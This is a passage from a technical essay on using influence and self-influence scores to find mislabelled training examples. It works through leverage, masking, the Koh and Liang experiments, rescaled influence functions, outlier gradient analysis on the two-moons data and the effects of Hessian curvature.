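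The leverage factor depends on how much the other examples resist a change in the weights. Each example contributes $q(1-q)\,xx^\top$ to the Hessian, where $q$ is the model's probability for the label $+1$. Since $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 for an example on the decision boundary and about 0.01 for one classified with 99 per cent confidence, most of the resistance comes from examples that the model is unsure about. Suppose a mislabelled email contains a word that no other email contains. The model can change the weight on that word without raising its loss on any other email, so only the email itself and any penalty on large weights resist the change, and the leverage factor is large. If the email contains only common words, any change in the weights that suits its wrong label also raises the loss on many correctly labelled emails.

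Koh and Liang show how influential a training example can be when few others constrain the same weight, although they measured influence on a test patient's loss, not self-influence. They trained a logistic regression to predict hospital readmission, using about 20,000 diabetic patients and 127 features. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so 3 of the remaining 4 were readmitted cases, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The weight on the feature marking a child did not stand out, since 14 other features had larger weights. But when Koh and Liang computed influences on one misclassified child, each of the 4 remaining children, whose records were all correct, was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. So few patients shared the feature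 that the rest of the data barely constrained its weight.

### Two tests by Koh and Liang

The handwritten-digit test described earlier, in which influence estimates closely matched retraining, used a logistic regression with about seven training images per parameter and a penalty on large weights. Both conditions make a first-order estimate more likely to be accurate. The estimates still matched retraining when Koh and Liang replaced the exact solution for the inverse Hessian with a random approximation that needs less computation. They averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps, each step using one randomly drawn image, so the calculation used fewer draws than there were training images. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

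This test supports the formula for how removing an example shifts the parameters, which self-influence also uses. It does not test self-influence directly, because Koh and Liang compared losses on a misclassified test image rather than on the removed examples. At least in least squares, removing an example changes the prediction most, relative to the prediction's standard error, at that example's own inputs, so the approximation has to estimate a larger change there.

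Their spam experiment tested self-influence as a tool for finding errors. They trained a logistic regression on 4,147 emails from the Enron1 data set, using the words in each email as inputs, and kept 1,035 emails for testing. They flipped the labels of a random 10 per cent of the training emails (about 415). Then they simulated a reviewer who goes down a list of the training emails and corrects each flipped label. They compared lists ordered by self-influence, by training loss and at random, and repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips.

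Self-influence did better than both random order and ranking by training loss. Koh and Liang plotted the share of flipped labels found and the test accuracy against the share of emails checked, but did not quote a detection rate in the text. Random order is easy to beat, since a reviewer using it has to check half of the emails, on average, to find half of the errors. The comparison with training loss is more informative. In logistic regression, ranking by loss is the same as ranking by $r$, because both depend only on the probability given to the recorded label. Self-influence differs from that ranking only through the leverage factor, so that factor must account for the improvement over training loss.

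Leverage alone cannot find randomly flipped labels, but the five-point example suggests why it helps when combined with the residual. When an email has unusual words, a wrong label pulls the model's prediction towards itself, which makes the residual smaller. A moderate residual at high leverage is therefore stronger evidence of a wrong label than the same residual at low leverage. The Carnegie Mellon notes make the same point about linear regression, where the variance of a residual is proportional to $1 - h$, so residuals at high-leverage points are usually small.

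### What the argument needs

The case for checking high scores first in a convex model rests on four premises:

1. The training loss has a single minimum, both with and without the example, and training reaches it.
2. The Hessian at that minimum gives a good estimate of how far the parameters would move.
3. The wrong examples are few, and scattered enough that the remaining data contradict each of them.
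4. The training set has many more examples than the model has parameters.

If these conditions hold, a wrong example has a large leave-one-out residual because the other training examples contradict it. Most of that residual remains when the example is included in training, so the example gets a high self-influence score.

A convex model's training loss can have a single minimum with an example in the training set and none without it. Suppose a logistic regression has only an intercept, and 90 of 100 emails have the label "not spam". The formula predicts that removing one of the 10 spam emails raises the loss on that email by 0.090, and the true rise is 0.095. If only one of the 100 emails is spam, the formula predicts a rise of 0.99. But without that email every label is "not spam", and the training loss keeps falling as the intercept grows, so there is no minimum to compare with. A penalty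 on large weights, like the one in the digit model, restores a single minimum.

The Hessian of a least-squares loss, which describes its curvature, is the same at every setting of the parameters, so removing an example changes it only by subtracting that example's contribution. In logistic regression, the curvature also changes as the parameters move. Li and colleagues assume that the third derivative of the loss is bounded, which limits how fast the curvature can change. Removing one email out of thousands usually shifts the parameters only slightly, so under this assumption the Hessian stays roughly right.

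The spam experiment meets the requirement that errors be few and scattered. One label in ten was wrong, and the wrong labels were flipped at random, so similar emails were unlikely to share a wrong label. Real labelling errors can be less scattered, and examples that share a mistake lower each other's scores, as happened with the duplicated cat photograph.

The number of parameters matters because the average leverage is $p/n$. A model with 100 parameters and 10,000 examples has an average leverage of 0.01, so a typical wrong example keeps 99 per cent of its leave-one-out residual when it is included in training. In the five-point example the average is 0.4, and the wrong point, with a leverage of 0.6, keeps only 40 per cent of its error of 4. When a linear model has as many independent parameters as examples, every leverage is 1 and the fit passes through every point, so all the residuals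 and all the values of $r^2h$ are zero.

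## When a convex model also hides its outliers

Even when the training loss is convex, a wrong example can rank below correct ones if other examples share its error, or if the model has nearly as many parameters as examples.

### Two copies of one error

Adding a second copy of the wrong point $(2, -2)$ to the five-point example changes the least-squares line from $y = -0.8 + 0.2x$ to the flat line $y = -1$.

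| $x$ | $y$ | Residual $r$ | Leverage $h$ | $r^2h$ | Exact rise in own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −1 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 2.27 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.13 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.78 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.78 |

Two correct points now rank above both copies of the wrong point. The exact effects also rank these two correct points highest, so the first-order approximation is not the cause. Removing one copy leaves the other to pull the line down, so the prediction at $x = 2$ moves only from $-1$ to $-0.4$. Removing both copies changes the line to $y = x$, which raises the prediction to 2 and the loss on each copy from 0.5 to 8.

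Statisticians call this masking: an outlier escapes detection because of other outliers in the data. The most harmful outliers can pull the model so far towards themselves that it fits them well. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, warn that many people find masking hard to believe because they expect outliers to stick out from the fitted model. The opposite mistake is swamping, in which a good observation looks like an outlier because the real outliers have pulled the fit away from it. The point $(1, 1)$ is swamped here, with the largest residual of the six even though it lies exactly on the line through the other correct points.

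The score drops quickly as copies accumulate. With $c$ copies of the wrong point, each has a residual of size $4/(1 + 1.5c)$ and a leverage of $1.5/(1 + 1.5c)$, so

$$r^2h = \frac{24}{(1+1.5c)^3}.$$

That is 1.536 for one copy, 0.375 for two and 0.144 for three. Both factors shrink, so looking at leverage alone doesn't help either. The wrong point had a leverage of 0.6 when it was alone, but two copies have 0.375 each, and the correct point at $x = -2$ now has the highest leverage. According to SAS's documentation page *Combining Robust Residual and Robust Distance*, Rousseeuw and van Zomeren (1990) warned that several outliers together need not have high leverage, because they also shift the mean and spread used to measure it.

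### Fitting on a trusted core

Rousseeuw and van Zomeren proposed measuring residuals and distances from a fit that outliers can barely affect. One such fit is least trimmed squares. The analyst chooses how many points to keep, and the method searches for the subset of that size with the smallest sum of squared residuals around its own line. Every point, kept or not, then gets a residual from that line. Hubert and colleagues prefer to look for good points first because finding enough of them is easier than finding all the bad ones.

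In the six-point example, a core of four points gives the line $y = x$, which passes through the correct points and misses both wrong points by 4. A core of five must include at least one wrong point, and the best one includes both, because leaving out $(1, 1)$ reduces the sum of squared residuals to 3.0, while leaving out a wrong copy reduces it only to 6.4. An analyst who expects one error when there are two therefore discards a correct point and keeps both errors. Hubert and colleagues usually keep about 75 per cent of the data, which protects against up to a quarter being wrong. Smaller cores can raise that limit to about half.

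They illustrate the benefit with 677 metal parts from a new Philips production line, each described by nine measurements. Ordinary distances from the mean showed only a few isolated outliers. Distances from a robust core showed a strongly deviating group between the 491st and the 565th part, which the company's engineers could explain. In a survey of 132,402 objects in the sky, the same method separated a majority of mainly stars from a group of outliers that were mainly galaxies and had been recorded correctly.

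### Why single scores do not add up

Another response to masking is to score groups of examples, since removing both wrong points has a large effect. The first-order estimate for a group is the sum of its members' estimates, so the search only requires ranking the examples and taking the top few. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this method can fail in linear regression even when each example's individual effect is exact.

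Suppose we remove a set $S$ of examples whose residuals form the vector $r_S$. The errors on those examples after refitting are

$$(I - M_S)^{-1}\, r_S,$$

which generalises the leave-one-out residual $r/(1-h)$. The matrix $M_S$ has the leverages of the removed examples on its diagonal. Its other entries are cross-leverages, which measure how far one example's recorded value moves the fitted value at another. Adding up exact single effects amounts to ignoring the cross-leverages, and the first-order estimate ignores $M_S$ altogether.

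For $c$ identical copies the formula reduces to $r/(1 - ch)$. Compared with removing one copy, removing all of them changes any prediction by a factor of

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch},$$

which is always more than $c$ and grows without limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$. The two copies of $(2, -2)$ have a leverage of 0.375 each, so the factor is 5. The prediction at $x = 2$ moves by 0.6 without one copy and by 3 without both, whereas adding the single effects would give 1.2. Hu and colleagues call this amplification.

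They also describe cancellation, in which removing a second example undoes part of the effect of removing the first. This happens with the six points. The model's prediction at $x = 1.2$ is $-1$. Removing one wrong copy raises it to $-0.56$, and removing $(-2, -2)$ instead raises it to $-0.96$. Removing both raises it to $-0.64$, a smaller increase than from removing the wrong copy alone.

One improvement is to remove the top-ranked example, refit the model, rank again and repeat. Hu and colleagues found that this greedy procedure selected more influential sets than a single ranking did in linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on the related problem of detecting whether dropping less than 1 per cent of the data can change the sign of a regression coefficient.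 They cite a microcredit trial of more than 16,500 households in which dropping 15 households produced a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. The greedy procedure was the only method that passed all their tests.

It can still fail. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give a five-point example in which the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three. The greedy procedure removes that point first and has no way to put it back. Trying every set is rarely practical: at a microsecond each, the sets of 10 among 100 examples would take about 200 days. But for a single coefficient there is a shortcut. With the adjustment for all other variables held fixed, and with $x$ and $r$ standing for the adjusted input and its residual, removing $S$ changes the coefficient by exactly

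$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i \notin S} x_i^2}.$$

Konrad and Kuschnig guess a value $\eta$ for the largest achievable ratio, score each example by $x_i r_i + \eta x_i^2$ and take the top $k$. They use the ratio for that set as the next $\eta$ and repeat until the set stops changing. The final set is the most influential one of its size. The term $\eta x_i^2$ accounts for the curvature lost when an example is removed, which a first-order score leaves out.

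These searches all need a stated target, and self-influence has none beyond each example's own loss. In the six-point data, repeatedly deleting the point with the highest $r^2h$ removes $(1, 1)$ and then $(-2, -2)$. Both points are correct, and deleting the first tilts the line further the wrong way. Repeatedly deleting the point whose removal raises the slope most removes one wrong copy and then the other, but this works only because someone already suspects that the slope is too low.

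### Many parameters and few examples

A single error can be hard to detect even without similar errors to mask it, if the model has almost as many parameters ($p$) as training examples ($n$). The average leverage is $p/n$, so most examples then have a leverage near 1, and the first-order estimate falls far short of the true effect.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this by multiplying each example's estimated parameter shift by $1/(1-h)$. This removes the example's own contribution from the curvature. In logistic regression the leverage becomes

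$$h_i = \tfrac{1}{n}\, q_i(1-q_i)\; x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i,$$

with $q_i$ the model's probability for one of the two labels, and the correction needs no further matrix inversion. In least squares the rescaled shift is exact. For the original five points it puts the prediction at $x = 2$ on the correct value of 2, and computing the loss there gives the true rise.

They tested the correction on logistic regressions with a mild penalty on large weights, removing between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training data at a time and retraining. The data sets differ greatly in how many examples they have per parameter:

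| Data set | Parameters $p$ | Examples $n$ | $p/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |
| Cats and dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Sound clips (ESC-50) | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| Spam (Enron) | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| Dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |

The plain estimates usually underestimated the true changes, while the rescaled ones were close to them. On the film reviews, the two kinds of estimate agreed when there were many more examples than parameters. As Rubinstein and Hopkins cut the number of reviews, the plain estimates became less accurate, while the rescaled ones remained much more accurate.

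Underestimating every example's influence by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that this is why influence estimates often correlate well with retraining despite being too small. It would also explain how self-influence could find flipped labels in Koh and Liang's spam experiment, which used the same Enron emails and so probably had few examples per parameter. But leverage can vary between examples. For cats and dogs, the error varied so much with how the removed examples were chosen that a larger plain estimate sometimes went with a smaller true effect.

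One of their tests resembles a search for wrong labels. They added a single mislabelled image to a training set of cars and trucks, retrained without it, and compared the change in the model's output for that image with the plain and rescaled estimates. The plain estimate tended to be too small, and the rescaled one was much closer. They did not measure how high the mislabelled image would rank in a list for a reviewer, so the test supports the accuracy of the rescaled estimate more than its use for finding wrong labels.

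Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, work out how fast the plain estimate deteriorates in one simple case, logistic regression with normally distributed inputs and $p$ much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. When one random example is removed, the plain estimate of the parameters is off by about $p^{3/2}/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A Newton step, which uses the curvature of the remaining data, is off by about $p/n^2$. For a single example, the Newton step and the rescaled estimate are the same, so rescaling reduces the error by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{p}$.

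For a large random group they add a second correction, $n/(n-k)$, where $k$ is the number of examples removed. Dropping 5 per cent of the data at random also removes about 5 per cent of the curvature, so the parameters move about 5 per cent further than the sum of the single-example effects. Neither correction unmasks the two copies of $(2, -2)$, because rescaling brings each score closer to the exact leave-one-out effect, and in that example the exact effects are in the wrong order.

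### A model that fits every point

When the inputs of the $n$ examples are linearly independent, a linear model can fit every recorded value exactly, so $r^2h$ is zero for both right and wrong examples. Every leverage is 1, so the leave-one-out residual $r/(1-h)$ becomes $0/0$.

Removing an example can still have an effect. Suppose five emails each contain the same common word and one word found in no other email, once each. The correct label is $+1$ for all five, but the last is mislabeled $-1$. A linear model with a weight for each of the six words can fit all five labels in infinitely many ways, so we use the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. It gives the common word a weight of 0.5, the four correct emails' own words 0.5 each, and the mislabeled email's own word $-1.5$. Without the mislabeled email, the common word's weight is 0.8, so the model predicts 0.8 for that email,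 an error of 1.8 from its recorded label. Without one of the correct emails, the model's error on that email is only 0.6.

Ridge regression recovers some of this information. It adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the summed loss, which gives the model a single best fit for any positive $\lambda$ and stops it from matching the labels exactly. Let $K = XX^\top$ be the matrix of inner products between the examples' inputs. The residuals and leverages are then

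$$r = \lambda\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y, \qquad 1-h_i = \lambda\left[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\right]_{ii}.$$

Both $r_i$ and $1 - h_i$ contain a factor of $\lambda$, which cancels in the leave-one-out residual $r_i/(1 - h_i)$. This residual therefore stays finite as $\lambda$ shrinks, although $r^2h$ falls towards zero as $\lambda^2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the wrong email has a first-order score of 0.017 and each correct one has 0.002. The wrong email is correctly ranked first, but its loss actually rises by 1.58 when it is left out, about 93 times its score.

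The wrong email does not always have the highest score. If it uses its own word three times instead of once, the model can fit the wrong label with a smaller weight on that word, so the penalty is smaller and the residual shrinks. The wrong email's score drops to 0.00036, below the 0.00051 of each correct email, and a reviewer would reach it last. Dividing each residual by $1-h$ gives the leave-one-out error, which ranks the wrong email first again, at 1.78 against 0.32 for each correct email.

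Damping adds the same kind of term to the Hessian as a ridge penalty, but it does not have the same effect on the scores because it is applied only after training. By then, an interpolating model's residuals are zero, so each example's gradient is zero, and its self-influence score is zero regardless of the damping.

Rubinstein and Hopkins varied the strength of the penalty on the dogs-and-fish data, where the model has more parameters than training examples. Plain influence estimates were accurate only when the penalty was strong, while the rescaled estimates were accurate at every strength they tried. A strong penalty lowers every leverage, which brings the factor $1/(1-h)$ close to 1. But it also changes the model, which then fits its training labels less closely.

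## The two-moons experiment: mixed influence scores in a small neural network

A common explanation for poor influence scores in neural networks is that the training loss is not convex, although convex models can hide outliers too. In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025) illustrate the contrast between convex models and neural networks with two artificial data sets, each with two input features so the points can be plotted.

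### Two data sets and two models

The convex experiment used 150 training points and 100 test points, drawn from two clusters that a straight line can separate. Five training points in each class had flipped labels, and the model was a logistic regression. The non-convex experiment used "two moons", a standard benchmark in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. It had 250 training points, with 10 labels flipped in each class, and 100 test points. The model was a neural network with two hidden layers.

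They scored each training example $z_j$ by its influence on a summed loss:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_j) = \sum_{z} g_z^\top H^{-1} g_{z_j}.$$

A negative score marks an example as harmful. The paper's printed formula has an extra minus sign, which contradicts its rule for reading the score. In the logistic regression, the flipped points had large negative scores, and the others had positive scores or scores close to zero. In the network, the scores of flipped and correct points overlapped.

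This score differs from self-influence, which would use $g_{z_j}$ on both sides of $H^{-1}$. The plots therefore show that influence on a summed loss fails in a network, but showing whether self-influence also fails would require separate evidence.

### The inner-product score

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, ran nearly the same experiment. The two papers share two authors, so this is not an independent replication. The logistic regression data had the same design. The main text gives 200 two-moons training points, 20 of them flipped, although the appendix gives 250. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units and one output, with 1,185 parameters in total. The influence scores of the flipped points were again separate from those of the correct points in the logistic regression, but mixed with them in the network.

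Yang and colleagues compared these scores with a simpler one, the inner product, which leaves out the inverse Hessian:

$$\text{IP}(z_j) = v^\top g_{z_j}, \qquad v = \sum_{z \in V} g_z,$$

where $V$ is a held-out validation set. It is TracIn computed at the final checkpoint only, without the learning rate. In the logistic regression, it ranked the examples almost exactly as the influence score did. In the network, it still separated the flipped points, all of which had negative scores.

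The influence score compares each training gradient with $H^{-1}v$, and the inner product compares it with $v$. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues give the angle between these two vectors as 0.66° for the logistic regression and 94.36° for the network. If training gradients were equally likely to point in any direction, the fraction of examples for which the two scores had opposite signs would be the angle divided by 180°. This would be 0.4 per cent for the logistic regression and 52 per cent for the network. So in the network, if one score separates the examples cleanly, there is little reason to expect that the other will too.

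The paper attributes this result to inaccuracies in approximating the Hessian. When $H$ is positive definite, $v^\top H^{-1} v$ is positive, so the angle between $v$ and $H^{-1}v$ must be less than 90°. The reported angle is not, so either the inverse used had a negative eigenvalue or the angle comes from the reduced-dimension projection used to draw the network's vectors. The paper does not specify which.

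The angle of 0.66° also means that curvature made almost no difference in the convex case. The logistic regression's scores would still have separated the flipped points if nearly any positive definite matrix close to a multiple of the identity had replaced the inverse Hessian, so this result is weak evidence that the inverse Hessian works well in convex models.

The two models differ in their number of parameters as well as in convexity. A logistic regression on two features has three parameters, counting the intercept, for 150 examples. Yang and colleagues' network has about six parameters per example. Wrong examples are also hard to find in convex models with that many parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that non-convexity alone causes the mixing. A logistic regression with about as many features as examples would be a better comparison.

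### Outlier gradient analysis

Chhabra and colleagues propose a method that needs no Hessian. They point out that the summed gradient and the inverse Hessian in the influence formula are the same for every training example, so examples differ only in their own gradients. They also assume that harmful examples are a small minority in a trained model. They therefore hypothesise that some outlier detector can find the harmful examples from the gradients alone.

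The method, outlier gradient analysis, has four steps:

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Compute the gradient of each training example's loss at the trained parameters.
3. Run an outlier detector on these gradients and flag a chosen number of examples.
4. Remove the flagged examples and train again.

They tried three detectors. An isolation forest builds many trees, each of which repeatedly splits a sample of the gradients at a random value of a random coordinate. An unusual gradient tends to end up alone after few splits, so a short average path marks an outlier. The other two detectors flag the examples with the largest gradients, measured by the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the entries) or the L2 norm (the ordinary length). The computation grows in proportion to the number of examples and the number of parameters. Most of their experiments used only the gradients of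 the network's last layer.

The hypothesis does not follow from the influence formula. The formula takes the inner product of each gradient with one fixed vector, so the sign of the score depends on which side of a plane through the origin the gradient lies on. An outlier detector flags gradients that are far from the others in any direction. A rare, correctly labelled example may have a large gradient on the helpful side of the plane, and the detector would flag it along with the mislabelled examples. This problem can't show up in the two-moons data because the flipped labels are almost the only unusual thing in them.

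### Detection accuracy can mislead

Chhabra and colleagues compared their method with six influence scores and three scores based on the model's confidence. They measured how accurately each method classified the 250 training points as flipped or correctly labeled, and the network's test accuracy after retraining without the flagged points. The third column below, which is not from their paper, gives the number of flipped labels that each method must have found if it flagged 25 points, one tenth of the training set.

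| Method | Detection accuracy (%) | Flipped labels found, out of 20 | Test accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | – | 90 |
| Three confidence scores (each) | 82 | 0 | 89 |
| Exact Hessian | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Gradient tracing, LiSSA, DataInf (each) | 82 | 0 | 91 |
| Self-LiSSA | 82 | 0 | 90 |
| Self-DataInf | 90 | 10 | 87 |
| Isolation forest | 96 | 17 or 18, if it flagged 24 or 26 | 96 |
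| L1 norm | 98 | 20 | 87 |
| L2 norm | 98 | 20 | 87 |

The "exact Hessian" row and the row below it measure influence on a summed loss. Self-LiSSA and Self-DataInf measure self-influence, using LiSSA and DataInf to approximate the inverse Hessian.

A detection accuracy of 82 per cent is worse than that of a method that flags nothing, which would score 92 per cent because 230 of the 250 labels are correct. If a method flags $k$ points and $h$ of them are flipped, it makes $k - h$ false alarms and misses $20 - h$ flipped labels, for a total of $k + 20 - 2h$ mistakes. With $k = 25$, accuracy ranges from 82 per cent (45 mistakes), when every flag is a false alarm, to 98 per cent (5 mistakes), when the method finds every flipped label.

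Chhabra and colleagues do not give the number of examples flagged in this experiment, but 25 would explain why seven methods tie at exactly 82 per cent, the lowest score possible with that number. The isolation forest must have flagged a different number, since its 96 per cent means 10 mistakes, and flagging 25 always gives an odd number of mistakes, $25 + 20 - 2h$.

If the seven methods did flag 25 points, they did worse than chance, because 25 random points would include two flipped labels on average. An uninformative score would miss all 20 flipped points about one time in nine, but seven such misses suggest that at least some of the scores put the flipped points at the wrong end of the ranking.

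The confidence scores are especially hard to reconcile with the gradient norms. In a two-class network, the length of an example's gradient is its residual times the length of the output's gradient. Self-confidence, one of the confidence scores, is the probability of the recorded label, so ranking by it is the same as ranking by residual. If the L2 norm found all 20 flipped labels and self-confidence found none, at least 20 correctly labeled points must have had residuals at least as large as every flipped point's, but shorter gradients. This could happen if the output gradients at those points were unusually short. Sorting the confidence scores in the wrong direction would also explain the results, and anyone can check this in the published code.

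### Which loss goes into the sum

In Chhabra and colleagues' formula, the sum can run over either the training set or a validation set. They computed the influence scores for the table from training data alone, but do not say which set they used for the plots. The choice matters because the training gradients sum to zero at an exact minimum of the training loss with no penalty on the weights. Every example's influence on the summed training loss is then also zero, whether its label is right or wrong.

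The model that predicts a single number for the labels 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13 shows how different the scores can be:

| Score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the minimum, $\theta = 5$ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −8 |
| Self-influence | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 64 |
| Influence on the loss of a held-out 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | −16 |
| Influence on the summed training loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, if training stops at $\theta = 5.1$ | 1.55 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.55 | −3.95 |
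| The same, if training stops at $\theta = 4.9$ | −1.45 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.45 | 4.05 |

Self-influence and influence on the held-out loss both single out the 13. Influence on the summed training loss does so only if training stops away from the minimum, and its sign depends on which side of the minimum training stops. If training stops at 5.1, the 13 appears harmful. If it stops at 4.9, the 13 appears to be the only helpful example, so removing examples in order from the most negative score would remove it last. The model is convex, so non-convexity does not contribute to this.

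Training rarely stops at an exact minimum, so the sum of a network's training gradients may be mostly what was left when training ended. This could explain why gradient tracing, LiSSA and DataInf found so few of the flipped labels in the two-moons network. All three start from the same summed gradient, and if it pointed the wrong way, they could all rank the flipped labels last.

A penalty on the weights gives the sum a more useful direction. If training minimises the average loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, the training gradients at the minimum sum to $-n\lambda\hat\theta$ instead of zero. For logistic regression, with $p_j$ the probability given to the recorded label, the score becomes

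$$\mathcal{I}(z_j) = n\lambda\,(1-p_j)\; y_j\, \hat\theta^\top H^{-1} x_j.$$

When $H^{-1}$ is close to a multiple of the identity, this is negative for examples whose recorded label disagrees with the prediction, and large in magnitude because their residual $1 - p_j$ is large. For confidently fitted examples, it is positive and close to zero. Chhabra and colleagues describe this same pattern for their logistic regression, so their plot could come equally well from the training set, if they fitted the model with a penalty, or from a clean validation set.

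If Yang and colleagues used the held-out examples that their formula specifies, the choice of set cannot explain the mixing they report. Their result remains evidence that the inverse Hessian can degrade an influence score in a small network. But they don't say how they approximated the inverse for this experiment or how much damping they added. The network has 1,185 parameters, so its exact Hessian has about 1.4 million entries, and an ordinary computer can invert it in seconds.

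### Gradient length is a self-influence score

The L2 detector in Chhabra and colleagues' table ranks examples by a form of self-influence, since the squared L2 norm of a gradient is the one-checkpoint TracIn score without the learning rate. It detects bad examples with 98 per cent accuracy in the same non-convex network whose plotted influence scores overlap. The experiment therefore does not show that self-influence itself mixes good and bad examples in networks.

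The success of the inner product in the network of Yang and colleagues is related. At a minimum without a penalty, the gradients of the correct training examples must cancel those of the wrong ones. If a clean validation set behaves like the correct training examples, its summed gradient $v$ points roughly against the sum of the wrong examples' gradients. For a wrong example $z_j$, with $W$ the set of all wrong examples, this gives

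$$v^\top g_{z_j} \;\approx\; -c\left(\lVert g_{z_j}\rVert^2 + \sum_{k \in W,\; k \neq j} g_{z_k}^\top g_{z_j}\right),$$

where $c$ is the ratio of validation examples to correct training examples. The first term in the brackets is the wrong example's own self-influence without the Hessian. The second is its overlap with the other wrong examples, which makes the score more negative when they pull the parameters in similar directions. Influence on held-out loss can therefore gain from shared errors that would lower each example's leave-one-out self-influence. The approximation breaks down if the network has overfitted, since its gradients on held-out examples are then larger than on correct training examples.

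If the L2 detector used only the last layer, another, simpler explanation for its success is that its gradients came from a convex part of the model. With the earlier layers fixed, the last layer of a two-class network is a logistic regression on the outputs of the hidden units, so the loss is convex in the last layer's weights even though the whole network is non-convex. Chhabra and colleagues took last-layer gradients "in most cases" but don't specify whether they did so for two moons.

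Self-influence did worse in the versions that used curvature. Self-DataInf found 10 of the 20 flipped labels and Self-LiSSA none, if both flagged 25 points. Chhabra and colleagues adapted their LiSSA code from Kwon and colleagues, who ran it for only 10 iterations. In its basic form, started from the gradient itself, LiSSA multiplies the part of the gradient along a direction of curvature $\lambda_k$ by

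$$1 + (1-\lambda_k) + (1-\lambda_k)^2 + \dots + (1-\lambda_k)^{10}$$

after 10 iterations, where the true inverse would multiply it by $1/\lambda_k$. For a curvature of 0.01 the two factors are about 10.5 and 100, so a short run underweights flat directions. For a curvature of 3 the sum is 683 instead of a third, because the iteration diverges when the curvature exceeds 2, unless the code scales the Hessian down first. A poor result for Self-LiSSA may therefore reflect the solver and not the score it is meant to approximate.

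But approximation cannot fully explain the poor results. With the exact Hessian, influence on the summed loss had a detection accuracy of 90 per cent, better than with LiSSA or DataInf but still below the 92 per cent for flagging nothing. A network's exact Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, and inverting it exactly does not remove them. Summing over the training gradients may also have made this score less accurate, however accurate the Hessian.

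The table does not include the most direct test of self-influence, $g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z$ with the exact Hessian. Adding it at several levels of damping would help distinguish between the explanations. If the score improved steadily as damping increased, the problem would be the flat or negative directions of the Hessian, since heavy damping ranks examples by gradient length. If the score was good at every level, the problem would instead be the approximations and the summed training loss.

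### Better detection, worse retraining

Removing nearly all the mislabelled points did not reliably improve the network. The L1 and L2 norms had the best detection accuracy, but test accuracy fell from 90 to 87 per cent when Chhabra and colleagues removed the points these norms flagged. The isolation forest had slightly lower detection accuracy, but removing the points it flagged raised test accuracy to 96 per cent. Gradient tracing, by the same count, flagged 25 correctly labelled points and no mislabelled ones, and removing them raised test accuracy to 91 per cent.

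The test set has only 100 examples, so each example accounts for one percentage point of accuracy. An accuracy of 90 per cent has a standard error of 3 percentage points, as large as the drop after removing the examples the L2 detector flagged. The table gives no spread over repeated runs, although a small network trained from different starting parameters can learn a noticeably different boundary. The isolation forest's gain of 6 percentage points is the only large change, and it too comes from one small test set.

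The drop could still be real. A detector that flags 25 points when only 20 are wrong must discard at least 5 correct ones, and detectors based on gradient length choose the correct points that the model fits worst. In two moons, these points probably lie where the crescents come close together, and they help set the boundary there. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that choosing how many examples to flag remains unsolved for outlier detection in general. Here, flagging exactly 20 and repeating the training from many random starts would show whether accuracy fell because those 5 points were removed or by chance.

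## Curvature in deep networks: negative, flat and steep directions

The Hessian of a neural network usually has some negative eigenvalues and many close to zero. Self-influence divides by these curvatures, so a correctly labelled example can get an extreme score just because of the direction of its gradient. This may partly explain why the exact Hessian did worse than plain gradient length in the two-moons network.

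### A two-parameter example

Suppose a model has two parameters and its Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The training loss curves steeply upward along the first parameter and slightly downward along the second. A mislabelled example has the gradient $(2, 0)$, and a clean one has $(0.2, 0.5)$. Dividing each squared component by its curvature gives the self-influence scores:

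$$\frac{2^2}{2} = 2, \qquad\qquad \frac{0.2^2}{2} + \frac{0.5^2}{-0.1} = -2.48.$$

The mislabelled example ranks first only if we keep the sign of the scores. If we rank by absolute value, the clean example comes first, even though its squared gradient is 0.29 and the mislabelled example's is 4.

Damping adds the same positive number to both curvatures:

| Damping | Curvatures | Mislabelled score | Clean score |
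|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, −0.1 | 2.00 | −2.48 |
| 0.05 | 2.05, −0.05 | 1.95 | −4.98 |
| 0.15 | 2.15, 0.05 | 1.86 | 5.02 |
| 0.5 | 2.5, 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 3, 0.9 | 1.33 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 102, 99.9 | 0.039 | 0.003 |

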